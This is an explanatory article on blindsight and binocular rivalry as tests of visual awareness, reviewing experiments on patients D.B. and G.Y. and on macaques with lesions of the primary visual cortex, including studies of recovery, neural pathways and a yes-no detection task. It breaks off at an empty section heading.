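# Blindsight and binocular rivalry in monkeys as tests of visual awareness

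## What are blindsight and binocular rivalry, and what did they show in people?

Blindsight and binocular rivalry are conditions in which what a person reports seeing differs from what their visual system responds to. In blindsight, brain damage leaves someone blind in part of the visual field. The person denies seeing a light there but can still point to it, or say which way it moved, far more often than chance would allow. In binocular rivalry, someone with healthy sight looks at one picture with the left eye and a different picture with the right, and sees them alternately, although neither picture changes. From the late 1980s, neuroscientists reproduced both conditions in macaque monkeys, which they trained to respond in place of speech, to test whether they could study visual awareness in an animal too.

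Blindsight and binocular rivalry are both well suited to the contrastive paradigm, which compares cases with and without reported awareness while keeping the stimulus or the performance as constant as possible. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe the goal as finding the information processing and the patterns of neural activity that systematically distinguish the states people label "conscious" from all others. These are hard to isolate in everyday seeing. People report a bright light more readily than a dim one, but the bright light also stimulates the eye more strongly and people respond to it better, so a brain signal that grows with brightness could reflect awareness, stimulus strength or performance.

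The paradigm needs separate measures of awareness and performance. If researchers counted every correct answer as a sign of awareness, they could never find a correct answer without awareness, because their definition would rule it out. If they only asked people what they saw, they would miss anything the visual system did without the person's knowledge. So researchers record both and look for a dissociation, a result in which two measures that normally agree, such as locating a light and reporting it, disagree.

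### From the eye to the cortex

Most of the signals that leave the eye travel to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus deep in the brain, and from there to the primary visual cortex (V1, or the striate cortex) at the back of the head. V1 holds a complete map of the visual scene. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* describes it as the main gateway to a network of more than thirty further visual areas. Each side of the brain handles the opposite side of the scene, so a person who loses V1 on the right goes blind to the left of wherever he is looking. Doctors map the loss by flashing spots at many positions and asking the patient to say when one appears. The part of the visual field that the damaged V1 served is called the blind field.

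The primate retina projects to ten targets in the brain, and the pathways that bypass the main route to V1 contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve (Weiskrantz, 1996, *Blindsight revisited*). Some of these fibres run to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements and is the main visual centre in fish and birds. From there, signals can reach the cortex through the thalamus. Other fibres go directly to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus whose cells project to cortical areas beyond V1. A sparse population of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus also survives the loss of V1 and connects directly to those areas, including V5, which responds to motion.

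In Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder describes a test of the route through the superior colliculus. Her team asked a patient to press a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side, and sometimes showed a second square on his blind side at the same time. A grey second square sped up his response and made his pupils constrict more, but a purple one did neither. Only one type of cone in the retina detects the purple they used, and the superior colliculus gets no input from that type. This is good evidence that the colliculus produced the faster responses in this patient, but other abilities may depend on other routes. Some patients can tell wavelengths apart in the blind field without experiencing colour, and Weiskrantz favours surviving cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus as the explanation.

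### Patients D.B. and G.Y.

D.B., born in 1940, was the first person with blindsight whom researchers tested at length. In 1973 surgeons removed a malformation of blood vessels from the back of his brain on the right, along with most of V1 on that side, according to the surgical notes. The operation relieved his symptoms but left him blind in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises his first tests, which began with a flash of light in the blind field. When D.B. moved his eyes to where he guessed the flash had been, they landed only roughly near it. When he reached with a finger, he came close to the target, especially if it was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

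These were forced-choice tasks, in which a stimulus is always present and the subject must say where or which it is, guessing if necessary. Ordinary eye tests let a patient answer "nothing there" and stop. Weiskrantz knew the forced-choice approach from work on animals, including Helen, a monkey who still reached for things after losing V1 (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020, *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness*). He named the human condition blindsight, which means responding above chance to stimuli in the blind field while denying seeing them.

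G.Y., the most studied blindsight patient, was eight when a road accident destroyed V1 on the left side of his brain, except for a small region that serves the centre of gaze. He recalls of his boyhood, "I literally used to walk into lamp-posts." Phillips, who includes the remark in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that such patients see weakly and are too cautious to say so.

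Sceptics first suspected simpler errors, such as light from the stimulus scattering into the healthy part of the visual field. Weiskrantz answers with a control that uses the natural blind spot, the patch of retina without receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A light that falls wholly on that patch goes undetected, so too little of it scatters to produce a response. The same light gets reliable responses when it falls just outside the patch, still in the blind field. Sceptics also suspected that small islands of V1 had survived the damage. One patient did have such an island, one degree across. But G.Y. could trace the path of a moving target with his hand throughout his blind field, and brain scans found no active V1 that could account for it.

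Blindsight is also uncommon. On the evidence Weiskrantz had in 1996, only a minority of patients with V1 damage showed it. Injuries that damage V1 usually spread into neighbouring areas, which may destroy the targets that the side routes feed. Small changes to the stimulus can also greatly affect performance. G.Y. guessed at chance when a patch of light came on gradually, but almost perfectly when it came on slightly faster. Few people will sit through long sessions of guessing about things they cannot see. Researchers have therefore learned much of what they know about blindsight from intensive work with a handful of patients.

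### Four keys on every trial

In the early work, patients who denied seeing were mostly describing the task as a whole. In 1995 Weiskrantz, Barbur and Sahraie asked G.Y. about his awareness on each trial. A spot moved across his blind field in one of two directions, and he pressed one of two keys to report the direction, guessing if he had to. He then used two other keys, called commentary keys, to report whether he had been aware of the stimulus. He was to press "aware" if he had any experience of the event, however slight, and "unaware" only if he had none.

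Each trial had four possible outcomes, since his answer about the direction could be right or wrong and his commentary could be "aware" or "unaware". The trials he marked "unaware" matter most. He would have been right on about half of them by guessing.

He did much better than that. When the experimenters reduced the contrast of the spot by brightening the background, G.Y. reported awareness on far fewer trials, but his judgements of direction remained accurate. With slow spots, he reported no awareness at all and still got the direction right. Weiskrantz concludes that awareness required a narrower range of conditions than discrimination did. If G.Y.'s responses on the commentary keys had only reflected how well he was doing, reported awareness and accuracy should have fallen together.

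Because G.Y. could be equally accurate with and without awareness, researchers could scan his brain for activity that went with awareness, but they did not all find it in the same place. LeDoux and colleagues cite scans of a single patient in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active when he was aware. Zeki and ffytche, in *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), found that V5 was active in both cases, but more strongly with awareness. They also found that G.Y.'s awareness and accuracy usually rose and fell together, and concluded that losing V1 had uncoupled the two "only slightly". The commentary-key results alone would suggest a greater separation. G.Y. does give correct answers without awareness, but experimenters had to search for the conditions in which this happens.

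### A feeling that something happened

On "aware" trials, G.Y. would say that he knew something had moved, and in which direction, but that he had not seen it. Weiskrantz came to call this type II blindsight and kept type I for performance without any experience. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* traces the distinction back to soldiers with V1 wounds who could detect motion in their blind fields but little else.

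D.B. had such feelings as well. Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, showed him a faint striped patch in one of two time intervals and asked him which. He chose correctly on 87 percent of trials in his blind field but performed at chance in his sighted field. He pressed "aware" for 80 percent of the blind-field patches and compared the experience to "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen", but denied that it was anything like vision. When the experimenters mixed blind-field and sighted-field trials in random order, his blind-field accuracy was nearly unchanged at 84 percent, but he stopped reporting awareness, even though the patch was the same. His standard for choosing a commentary key seems to have depended partly on what the other trials were like.

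Stoerig and Barth (2001), in *Low-level phenomenal vision despite unilateral destruction of primary visual cortex*, tested whether the feeling is a kind of seeing. They showed G.Y. a bar in his blind field and altered a picture in his sighted field to find one he would accept as alike. They found no match for a flashed bar, though they lowered the picture's contrast, blurred it and added random blobs. Whenever he could make out anything, he called it simply "visual" and no match. For a moving bar, he accepted a faint textured shape that was visible only because it moved against a background of the same texture. He described the experience as "black on black", or like a mouse under a blanket. He also judged direction about equally well with the matched pair, scoring 97.5 percent correct in the sighted field and 94.5 percent in the blind one in the first full set of tests. Stoerig and Barth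 take the match to mean that he has real, if very poor, visual experience. Kentridge, a psychologist at Durham University, doubts that this follows for type II blindsight in general, because the fragments of processing that survive without V1 might not make sense as visual experiences. The match shows that G.Y. found the two experiences similar, but the similarity could lie in the information they gave him about motion.

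Newer studies suggest that patients usually have some awareness in the blind field. All eight patients in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reported at least occasional vision or some non-visual sensation there; one was "confident about color but not shape". *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* found a strong correlation between accuracy and awareness in a group of stroke patients, and the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most of them. Sorting patients into those with and without blindsight is therefore less informative than having them report their awareness on every trial, as in experiments with commentary keys.

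### Binocular rivalry

In the commentary-key experiment, G.Y.'s awareness fell when the spot became fainter or slower, so a difference in brain activity between his aware and unaware modes might come from the change in the spot. Binocular rivalry avoids this problem because what a person sees changes while the images shown to the two eyes stay the same.

To produce binocular rivalry, an experimenter uses mirrors to show each eye a different picture, perhaps a face to one and a house to the other. The brain cannot fuse the two, so the viewer sees the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, for as long as the pictures stay up. Researchers call an image dominant while the viewer sees it and suppressed while the viewer does not. Because the pictures stay the same, a brain signal that changes in step with these alternations cannot come from a change in the pictures.

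The transition between images can look quite different from one person to the next. In *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) had volunteers hold down one key for each image and neither during a transition. The key presses didn't record what the transitions looked like, but the volunteers described and drew them afterwards. The researchers counted twenty kinds of transition across 41 people. In some, patches of both images formed a mosaic. In others, one image lay over the other like a transparency, or the new image spread across the old one from an edge.

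Researchers also can't tell from the screen whether a viewer's report of "house" during rivalry is wrong. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore ran a further session with physical alternation, a control in which the display changes from one image to the other, so that the correct report is known. They based the timing of the changes on each person's earlier key presses. Although the participants were adults who had received their instructions in words, five did badly enough for the researchers to drop their data, and seven turned out to have swapped the two keys for one pair of images.

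### Subjects who cannot speak

Both methods rely on people's reports, even when people report by pressing a key. G.Y. knew what his commentary keys meant because somebody had told him, and the wording of such instructions matters a great deal. When Stoerig and Barth mapped his blind field with flashed spots, they asked him in one series to press a button when he "saw" something and in another when he "was aware" of something, changing only the instruction. In the second series, he responded to spots well inside the area that the first had marked as blind.

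Nobody can give a monkey either instruction. The physiologist David Ferrier recognized the general problem in the nineteenth century. He warned that a rabbit's cry when its foot is pinched "may be merely a reflex phenomenon", but thought one could at least ask human subjects. Forced-choice tasks came from animal research and carry over easily to monkeys, but the commentary does not, because a monkey learns what a key is for only from the rewards that follow when it presses it. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa write that a person's yes-or-no answer is an introspective report of awareness, while their monkeys' answer was "an economical decision to obtain reward".

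## What can macaques still do with light after losing V1?

Macaques that have lost V1 can still look towards a light in the blind field, reach for objects, and learn from a flash that predicts juice. But they need much more contrast than before the operation, follow moving targets badly, and take weeks of practice to become accurate. Patients with blindsight have many of the same abilities, although researchers have often tested the two groups in different ways.

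### Helen

In the late nineteenth century, the evidence suggested that people could see nothing without V1, and it was doubtful whether monkeys could see anything. Weiskrantz's history of the field, *Roots of blindsight* (2004), describes how experiments from the middle of the twentieth century onward changed this view by showing that monkeys kept some spatial and pattern vision even after losing V1 on both sides.

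Helen became the best known of these animals. She lost V1 on both sides as an adult, and Weiskrantz's student Nicholas Humphrey worked with her afterwards. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Humphrey took some of his lesioned monkeys for walks, during which they seemed to turn towards things, so he devised a reaching test and confirmed that they could locate objects by sight. Helen could find her way around, but according to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* she could not recognise faces or food.

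D.B. could tell an X from an O, but that does not necessarily mean he kept more vision than Helen did. He had lost V1 on one side only, and he was choosing between two shapes that the experimenters had named for him. Recognising a face or a piece of food among everything else in a room is much harder.

After Weiskrantz adapted the forced-choice testing used on monkeys such as Helen for patients, researchers returned to monkeys to find out whether they had blindsight too. Surgical lesions in monkeys can be far more precise than the damage a stroke or road accident causes in people, and experimenters can silence other parts of the same brain to see which ones the remaining vision depends on.

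### Knowing when to look

Most of the later experiments measure saccades, which are quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. The monkey first looks at a dot in the centre of the screen, called the fixation point. A target then appears elsewhere, and the monkey earns juice or water by looking at it.

In 1995 Tirin Moore and colleagues compared two versions of this task in monkeys with V1 lesions. In the uncued version, the fixation point stayed on, so the target's appearance was the only signal to move. In the cued version, the fixation point disappeared when the target appeared. Monkeys that had mostly stayed still when an uncued target appeared in the blind field often looked at it correctly when they had the cue.

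The uncued version resembles an ordinary eye test, and the cued version resembles a forced-choice task, since the monkey knows that a target is there and only has to find it. However, the disappearance of a fixation point also releases neurons in the superior colliculus from inhibition, which makes any saccade easier to start. A monkey might therefore respond more often in the cued version because its eyes were freer to move, regardless of what it saw.

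Moore's group reported in 1996 that monkeys that lost V1 on one side at two months old had more residual vision as adults than monkeys that lost it in adulthood. A young brain may be better able to strengthen other pathways, which is one reason to be careful when comparing G.Y., who was injured at age eight, with monkeys that had surgery as adults.

### Three weeks after surgery

Researchers usually test lesioned monkeys months after the operation, when their performance has settled. In *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026) tested two adult males only three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on the right side. They spared the region that serves the centre of gaze. They used both of Moore's tasks and placed the target, a small white dot, at 81 positions up to 35 degrees from the centre of the visual field.

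To earn a reward, a monkey had to start moving its eyes within a second, reach the target within a fifth of a second of starting, and keep looking at it. The researchers sorted failures into "misses", in which the monkey kept looking at the centre; "out-of-time" saccades, which started in the right direction but reached the target late or not at all; and "misdirected" saccades, which started at least 15 degrees away from the right direction.

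In the uncued task, both monkeys found targets on the sighted side more than 90 percent of the time but mostly missed those in the blind field. The researchers then examined the cue's effect at blind-field positions where a monkey had never been correct without it. At the median position, misses fell from 88.6 to 38.3 percent in one monkey and from 90.9 to 50.9 percent in the other. Misdirected saccades rose from 10.0 to 47.7 percent and from 7.7 to 45.5 percent, accounting for most of the drop in misses. Correct saccades hardly increased. Before surgery, both monkeys had been almost perfect at the same positions with or without the cue.

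The cue made these monkeys move their eyes, but seldom to the target. The uncued task included trials with no target, and after surgery the monkeys moved their eyes more often on those trials too. The rate rose from 3.2 to 6.8 percent in one monkey and from 0.7 to 7.5 percent in the other. These saccades tended to go towards the edges of the blind field. In one monkey, the misdirected saccades were spread in much the same way as the saccades made when there was no target, which suggests that many of them were a habit of checking the blind side rather than a response to the target. The monkeys may have learned that looking there was sometimes rewarded.

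The out-of-time saccades pointed within about two degrees of the target on average or by median, but this accuracy comes partly from the definition, because the researchers counted a saccade as out-of-time only if it set off towards the target. The definition doesn't explain why these saccades were common at some positions and absent at others. In the first monkey they clustered along the upper border of the blind field, where some weak ordinary vision may have survived. Sepe and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. They also had no target-free trials in the cued task, so they cannot tell how many of the extra saccades the monkeys would have made to a vanishing fixation point alone.

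### Recovery and practice

Monkeys locate targets in the blind field far better about two months after surgery than just after it. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (Yoshida, Hafed and Isa, 2017) describes two monkeys that chose the right target more than 95 percent of the time before surgery. Just after surgery, they fell to near chance in the blind field when there were two possible targets. By about eight weeks they were above 90 percent again and stayed there. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar* (Kinoshita, Kato and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar recovery with bright targets, to about 90 percent in roughly two months.

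In doctoral work in the 1960s, Alan Cowey found that monkeys' sensitivity in the blind field continued to improve for several months and that the blind field slowly shrank, with the weakest vision at its centre. The monkeys recovered only if they kept practising.

The monkeys practise a great deal. *Protocol for making an animal model of "blindsight" in macaque monkeys* (Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine at the laboratory that ran several of these experiments. Before surgery, a monkey spends about four weeks learning to sit with its head fixed and look at targets, eventually for two or three hours a day. The laboratory restricts its water and gives it about a fifth of a millilitre for each correct trial. One of Yoshida's monkeys resumed work six days after the operation, and the other after three weeks.

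Some of the signals that support recovered vision are present by one month after the lesion. Schmid, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Visually Driven Activation in Macaque Areas V2 and V3*, scanned monkeys between one and 22 months after V1 lesions. Two neighbouring visual areas, V2 and V3, still responded to stimuli in the blind field. The responses were about 70 percent weaker than before surgery and showed no systematic change over that period. If this also holds for monkeys in training, much of their later improvement probably comes from changes elsewhere in the brain, or from learning to act on a weak signal that was already there.

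People seem to differ from monkeys in the early weeks. Sepe and colleagues review studies in which some stroke patients could, in the first months, still judge motion and detect faint contrast in parts of the visual field classed as blind on eye tests. Patients tested long after their strokes had mostly lost these abilities unless they had trained. Training that started early also worked faster and improved vision across more of the blind field. Patients who don't practice may therefore lose some of the abilities that monkeys gain through practice, so a patient first tested in a laboratory years after a stroke is a poor match for a monkey that kept practicing throughout.

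### Brightness and movement

The clearest deficit in recovered monkeys is in sensitivity to contrast. Yoshida and colleagues defined contrast as the difference in brightness between target and background divided by their sum, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. The target could appear in any of four positions, so guessing would succeed on 25 percent of trials. The threshold was the contrast at which the monkey was right on 62.5 percent of trials, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

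When an arrow at the centre had correctly indicated the target's side, one monkey's threshold was 0.08 in the sighted field and 0.58 in the blind field. This means the target had to be about 17 percent brighter than the background in the sighted field and nearly four times as bright in the blind one. When the arrow had pointed the wrong way, the thresholds rose to 0.12 and 0.63. The monkey could therefore use what it knew about the target's likely side even in its blind field, as G.Y. could in a similar experiment. The second monkey also reacted faster after a correct arrow, but the arrow did not improve its accuracy in the blind field.

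The monkeys tested at three weeks may have aimed poorly partly because their target had too little contrast for even a practised monkey to find easily. The brightness values that Sepe and colleagues give imply a contrast of about 0.46, which is below the blind-field threshold of Yoshida's recovered monkey. Kinoshita and colleagues likewise found that their two monkeys, years after surgery, made correct saccades into the blind field less than 40 percent of the time when the contrast was lowered to 0.3 or 0.4. The screens and backgrounds differed, so these numbers are not strictly comparable.

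Blindsight patients do best with coarse patterns that flicker about 20 times a second, and *Orientation and Contrast Tuning Properties and Temporal Flicker Fusion Characteristics* reports that neurons in the monkey's superior colliculus prefer very similar stimuli. The patient D.B. has an advantage in his blind field with a faint striped patch. The monkeys' thresholds show no comparable advantage, but they were measured with small spots of light, which may not suit the remaining pathways as well.

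Monkeys seem to differ most from patients such as G.Y. in how they respond to movement. G.Y. could trace a moving target by hand. In *The role of striate cortex in the guidance of eye movements*, lesioned monkeys had to look at a target that jumped into the blind field and then kept moving. Their saccades fell short when the target was moving away from the centre and overshot when it was moving back, as one would expect if they aimed at where the target had recently been and made too little allowance for its motion. After the saccade, their eyes barely followed the target smoothly, although they could on the sighted side.

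The tasks require different abilities, however. G.Y. had to choose a direction or copy a path, and he could take his time. The monkeys had to combine position and speed within a fraction of a second and use the result to guide an eye movement. They might have done well if they had only had to press a key to report direction, and a patient with blindsight might do badly at smooth pursuit.

### Learning from a flash in the blind field

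Lesioned monkeys can remember the position of a blind-field target for up to two seconds before looking at it, and they can use a flash in the blind field to learn something new. Both abilities go beyond a simple saccade towards a light, which could be little more than a reflex.

In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) had two monkeys search a blank screen for a hidden area. When a monkey's gaze stayed in the area for 30 milliseconds, a flash appeared at the edge of the screen, in either the sighted or the blind field. The monkeys had already learned that the flash meant juice, which arrived two seconds later if they kept looking at the area for long enough. Each search began from a different point, so the monkeys could not repeat one eye movement.

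The monkeys got faster at finding the area in all 20 of the fully analysed sessions with the flash in the sighted field, and in 12 of 15 with the flash in the blind field. When the researchers left out the flash but kept the juice in some blocks of trials, the monkeys stopped improving until the flash returned. The delayed juice was evidently not enough to teach them where the area was, so they must have been learning from the flash.

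The monkeys stopped searching and looked away after a flash in the sighted field, but went on searching around the same spot after a flash in the blind field. Kato and colleagues infer that the monkeys were either unaware of the blind-field flash or unsure that it had appeared. The eye movements don't distinguish these possibilities, because a monkey that saw a faint flash and doubted it might also keep looking. The learning result is firmer, and on learning the monkey research has gone further than the human research. Kato and colleagues knew of only one comparable study in a blindsight patient, on a startle reflex that the patient had learned to associate with a visual signal.

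### Stray light and spared cortex

These results might not show vision without V1 if light from the target scattered into the sighted field, or if the surgeon left some of V1 in place. Sceptics raised both objections to the human work, and experimenters can answer them more fully in monkeys.

To control for stray light, Yoshida and colleagues used the natural blind spot, as Weiskrantz did with patients. They had found that their monkeys could not look correctly towards a target that fell on the blind spot in the sighted half of the visual field. This check requires the monkey to use one eye at a time, because each eye can see what falls on the other's blind spot. Sepe and colleagues tested their monkeys with both eyes open, so they could not run this check and cannot exclude stray light entirely.

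Weiskrantz points out that monkeys keep some vision even when examination has confirmed that all of V1 is gone, so surviving islands of V1 cannot be the general explanation for this in monkeys. Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues, who favoured the island explanation for patients, replied that one should not generalise from monkeys to people. Weiskrantz found this unconvincing because rhesus monkeys perform so much like people on ordinary tests of vision.

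Many of the later experiments left some V1 in place, usually on purpose, to preserve vision at the centre of gaze. The researchers then mapped what each monkey could see. One of Kinoshita's monkeys, for instance, kept its vision in part of the lower field, and drugs that disrupted its saccades in the blind field had no effect in the spared part. This suggests that the monkey used different pathways for the two parts of its visual field.

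### Two routes around the damage

Without V1, signals can still reach the rest of the visual cortex through surviving cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, or from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar. Researchers long disagreed about which route supports blindsight, partly because there was a convincing experiment for each.

*Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex* summarises a 2010 experiment on the lateral geniculate nucleus by Michael Schmid and colleagues. High-contrast stimuli in the blind field produced activity in several visual areas beyond V1, and the monkeys could locate them. When the researchers temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus on the damaged side, this activity disappeared and the monkeys could no longer detect the stimuli.

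Kinoshita and colleagues tested the other route in two monkeys with larger lesions. They first injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the part of the pulvinar that receives signals from the colliculus. The monkeys then made many more errors when looking into the blind field. However, the pulvinar lies close to the lateral geniculate nucleus, so some of the drug could have spread there.

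They therefore blocked only the connection between the colliculus and the pulvinar, using two viruses. They injected the first into the pulvinar. It travelled back along incoming nerve fibres to the cells those fibres came from and delivered a gene for a toxin that stops a cell from passing on signals. They injected the second into the colliculus, where it delivered a switch for that gene. Only cells that ran from the colliculus to the pulvinar received both, and the switch worked only while the monkey was taking the antibiotic doxycycline. After about ten days on the drug, the monkeys' saccades to some blind-field positions became slower and less accurate. The effect was moderate, but the spread of muscimol cannot explain it.

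Kinoshita and colleagues suggested that the size of the lesion explained why Schmid's experiment had pointed to the lateral geniculate nucleus. Schmid's monkeys had lost only part of V1 on one side, so most of the nucleus had probably survived. In Kinoshita's monkeys, surgeons had removed nearly all of V1 on one side, along with some of the tissue beneath and next to it. Years later, the type of cell in the nucleus that can bypass V1 had fallen to between 18 and 34 percent of its number on the intact side.

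On that account, the nucleus should matter little after a large lesion. Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues (2021) expected this in *Contribution of the Pulvinar and Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, where they silenced each structure in turn in the same two monkeys, both with large lesions. They counted the target positions where the monkeys' saccades typically missed and added up the counts over all sessions.

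| Structure silenced | Monkey O | Monkey T |
|---|---|---|
| Pulvinar, damaged side | 54 of 90 | 78 of 104 |
| Lateral geniculate nucleus, damaged side | 31 of 90 | 50 of 65 |
| Pulvinar, intact side | 2 of 90 | 2 of 75 |
| Lateral geniculate nucleus, intact side | 27 of 75 | 8 of 75 |

On the damaged side, the monkeys needed both the lateral geniculate nucleus and the pulvinar to guide saccades. This was true of monkey O within five months of surgery and of monkey T more than three years after it. On the intact side, they needed the lateral geniculate nucleus but not the pulvinar. The pulvinar therefore seems to take on a new role in guiding saccades after V1 is lost, and this change may be part of the recovery over the following weeks.

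The two earlier findings are therefore compatible, because each showed only that monkeys need a particular structure, not that the structure is enough by itself. If either route could support accurate saccades alone, silencing the other would have done little harm. Perhaps both routes send weak signals to the same cortical areas, and the monkey needs the sum of the two to find the target, but these experiments did not test this directly.

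The human evidence points more towards the lateral geniculate nucleus. Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate*, scanned 14 patients with V1 damage while they viewed moving stimuli. Only those with blindsight had kept a working connection between the nucleus and the cortical area that responds to motion, and the pulvinar showed no such difference. But scans show only which areas are active together, not what would happen if one of them were inactivated. The patients were also viewing motion, while most of the monkeys were looking at stationary spots, so the balance between the routes could depend on the task as well as the species. Age at the time of damage may also matter. *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight* reviews studies that link the colliculus to motion blindsight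 in people with damage from birth or early childhood, and the lateral geniculate nucleus to blindsight in people who lost V1 as adults.

### How close is the match?

Surgeons can confine a monkey's lesion mostly to V1, whereas damage from strokes and accidents is seldom so confined. Monkeys lose much more of their residual vision when the damage extends well beyond V1, so a monkey with a lesion limited to V1 probably keeps more vision than the average patient. Kinoshita and colleagues deliberately made large lesions, and argue that these are closer to G.Y.'s injury than the partial lesions in other monkey studies.

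The monkeys and patients differ even more in experience. Yoshida's two monkeys each completed around nine thousand trials on the arrow task alone, in ten sessions or fewer, after months of other work on similar targets. They had learned to look at such targets before they lost V1, and they earned a reward for each success. Most patients have no such history. G.Y. is a better match than most because he has spent so many years in laboratories, but that also makes him an unusual patient.

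The evidence also comes from very few monkeys. Most of these experiments used two, and some animals took part in several studies, so papers that seem to confirm one another sometimes describe the same animal. Each monkey completed enough trials for researchers to be confident about what it could do, but there are too few monkeys to estimate how many would recover this well. That proportion matters because blindsight seems to be uncommon in patients. If almost every trained monkey recovers, the difference could be due to the cleaner lesions, the practice or the species. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give patients and monkeys comparable training on the same task, starting at the same time after the damage.

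## How did lesioned monkeys come to classify lights they could locate as "no light"?

In experiments first published in 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig taught monkeys that had lost V1 on one side to touch a light when one appeared and an outlined square when none did. The monkeys learned this rule with lights in their sighted field. When a light then appeared in the blind field, they touched the square, although in an earlier task they had touched lights there almost without error. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson, in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (2010), describes these experiments as a primary source for the claim that nonhuman animals have blindsight.

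### The missing test

Until the 1970s, scientists generally believed that losing V1 did more harm to people than to monkeys. Cowey recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that they usually explained this by saying vision had come to depend more on the cortex as humans evolved. But researchers had been asking patients whether they saw anything, while rewarding monkeys for choosing correctly. The gap narrowed once Weiskrantz and others gave patients the kind of task used with monkeys.

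Nobody had yet given monkeys something like the patients' eye test. Cowey writes that he and Stoerig needed a yes-no task, in which some trials have no stimulus and the subject must indicate whether one appeared. Forced-choice tasks could not settle whether monkeys had blindsight, because a monkey that sees a light and one that has only unconscious information about its position both touch the same place and get the same reward.

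### Touching the light

In the forced-choice task, the monkey started each trial by pressing a square in the centre of a touch-sensitive screen. A light flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching the spot where it had been. There was always a light, so a monkey that guessed would be right a quarter of the time. According to Allen-Hermanson, the lesioned monkeys were right more than 90 percent of the time, even in the blind field.

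The monkeys did need brighter lights in their blind field. Cowey and Stoerig (1997), in *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*, varied the luminance of the light and found that sensitivity was 0.3 to 1.5 log units lower there, meaning that the weakest light a monkey could locate was between two and about 32 times as intense as in the sighted field. The monkeys were almost perfect with lights comfortably above this threshold.

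Weiskrantz cites a similar loss, of up to one log unit, in three patients whom Stoerig and Cowey had tested with coloured lights. Some of the loss may begin in the eye, because after V1 damage many of the retinal cells that carry signals from the blind field to the brain gradually die. Cowey had studied this degeneration in monkeys for years, and thought it helped explain why blindsight patients can tell some stimuli apart much more easily than others.

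Cowey and Stoerig also needed the threshold measurements to choose lights bright enough for a monkey to locate reliably in its blind field. A "no light" answer to a light it could barely locate would be unsurprising.

### Touching the square

For the yes-no task, the researchers added trials on which no light appeared. A large outlined square stayed on the screen throughout, on the monkey's sighted side. The monkey still earned a reward for touching a light, but on a blank trial it had to touch the square. Touching the square was its blank response, the trained signal that no stimulus had appeared.

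In the 1995 experiment, as Weiskrantz describes it, the monkeys learned the rule in the sighted field, with light and blank trials in random order. The researchers then presented probe lights in the blind field. At first these probes were rare, but in later work the researchers divided the lights more evenly between the two sides.

The monkeys learned the rule in the sighted field first because training them on blind-field lights might simply have taught them whichever answer earned a reward there. A probe in the blind field could then test how a monkey would extend a rule it already knew. The monkey had one response for a light and another for no light, so its choice indicated which of these the probe was more like to the monkey.

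*Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* reports that all three lesioned monkeys consistently chose the square when lights above threshold appeared in the blind field. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* describes correct responses to blind-field lights in the 1995 experiment as "virtually absent". Monkeys without lesions touched the lights on both sides and used the square only on blank trials, so the screen layout alone did not make healthy monkeys overlook lights on the side away from the square.

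Allen-Hermanson points out that the lesioned monkeys would still have earned a reward for touching a probe, so they had no incentive to ignore a light they had noticed. However, a monkey that always touched the "no light" square would never find out that touching the probe was also rewarded. Once this became a habit, each further "no light" response would add little evidence. The agreement among three monkeys is more persuasive.

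### The same flash in both tasks

Suppose a monkey has lost V1 on the left side of its brain, so its blind field is on the right. It presses the central square, and a bright light flashes in the top right corner. In the forced-choice task, the monkey must choose one of four corners and has no way to report that there was no light. The weak signals that reach its brain through surviving pathways only have to favour that corner over the other three. The monkey touches the top right corner and gets its reward.

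Several months later, the same monkey is doing the yes-no task. It presses the central square, and the same light flashes in the same corner. This time the outlined square is on the left of the screen, and the monkey has learned to touch it when no light appears. The monkey touches the outlined square. Someone who watched only this trial would conclude that the monkey was blind in that corner.

The light was the same in both tasks, but the outlined square was not on the screen during the forced-choice task, the number of places where a light could appear was different, and months passed between the tasks. Kelly and Mole (2006) object in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys* that a monkey might be conscious of a light in one task and not in the other.

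Even if the monkeys do have blindsight, it is odd that they did not use it in the yes-no task. They had located similar lights before and would still have been rewarded for doing so. Allen-Hermanson suggests that the monkey's conscious judgement that nothing is there overrides the unconscious signal that would guide its arm, since one arm cannot reach for the light and the square at once. This is speculative, but it fits the behaviour of patients, who usually have to be coaxed into guessing. Helen, who needed no coaxing, seems to be a counterexample, but she had no sighted field to rely on instead.

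### One light or two

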